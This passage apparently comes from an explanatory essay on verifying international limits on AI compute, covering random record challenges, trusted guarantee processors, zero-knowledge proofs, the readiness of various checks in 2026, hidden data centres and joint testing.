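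Random challenges would also make refusals easier to count. Suppose a violator has to withhold 1% of its records to hide a banned project, while a compliant country loses 0.1% of its records through faults. The verifier challenges 300 records, and the prior probability of a violation is 20%.

| Result of 300 challenges | Violating countries | Compliant countries | Probability of violation |
|---|---|---|---|
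| At least one failure | 95% | 26% | 48% |
| Two or more failures | 80% | 4% | 84% |

One missing record would be weak evidence, but several would be hard to explain as accidents. The countries would need to measure the fault rate in tests beforehand to have a basis for the 0.1% figure.

Secure hardware could do some of this work inside the chips' own enclosure. *Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a "guarantee processor" that sits beside an AI chip and certifies what the chip has done. Inspectors would have to check that nobody had rigged the processors. If 1,000 were rigged and inspectors took apart one in every thousand at random, they would have a 63% chance of examining at least one rigged processor.

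Cryptographic proofs would reveal the least. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) applies zero-knowledge proofs, the method behind the marble example for warheads, to language models. A developer commits to a model and proves, without revealing its weights, that it achieves a stated result on a given text. The auditor still learns the model's declared architecture. The proof covers only the model that the developer presents, so it cannot show that a country has no other models.

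A country will accept these devices only if it trusts them. A device that may have been rigged to leak everything removes only part of the disclosure cost, as a milder check would. In the secrecy example, where costs run up to 2 and the device catches every violator, a refusal is sure to prove a violation only if countries put the chance of rigging below 32%.

### What is ready now

| Check | Readiness in 2026 |
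|---|---|
| Counting chips and installing cameras | Usable now, with access to the sites |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Usable now, but of uncertain effectiveness |
| Power sensors | Measurements on real chips, but no complete system |
| Network taps | Main components on sale, but the complete system is still a design |
| Secure processors that rival states both trust | Not available |
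| Zero-knowledge proofs of large training runs | Not yet efficient enough |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as "currently deployable" but says it takes a lot of labour and cannot be continuous. Some parts of a network tap are already in commercial use. Cankaya writes in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that stock exchanges, for example, use similar devices to read data at very high speeds.

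Estimates differ on how long the rest will take. Alexander says the monitoring technology for Plan A would take one or two years to prepare. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that developers could design and test one version of the secure hardware in under two years, but that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed needed years of research. Baker and colleagues think countries will probably be able to get around the technical checks until that research has progressed substantially.

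Researchers also disagree about which technology to build. Aarne and Petrie think that existing commercial chips are too insecure for this purpose, but that rival states could design a trustworthy processor together. Cankaya recommends giving such chips a much lower priority, because three decades of work on nuclear verification have produced only extremely simple electronics that both sides can trust. In Cankaya's design, each country relies on its own computers, the computers check one another's results, and both sides need to trust only simple parts such as glass fibres. Forethought doubts that any system would be reliable if a cheater could set millions of expert-level AIs to look for weaknesses.

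Hidden data centres are a separate problem, because inspectors can't ask to see a site they do not suspect. A country with a hidden data centre could grant every request at its declared sites and still violate the agreement. Plan A estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. According to Alexander, the project's forecasters calculate that a country secretly using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

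Governments could start testing the equipment before they agree on any limits. Daley cites the international group of scientists who spent two decades developing and testing methods that the nuclear test-ban treaty later adopted, but thinks AI needs much shorter cycles. The American think tank IFP wants the US government to use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and countries with national AI institutes to develop the technical capacity for verification together. Joint tests could use models built for testing, so they need not expose any country's real models or military work. A government that declined to take part could not easily cite secrecy as the reason. But with no agreement in force, its refusal would be evidence of reluctance to accept limits, not of a violation.
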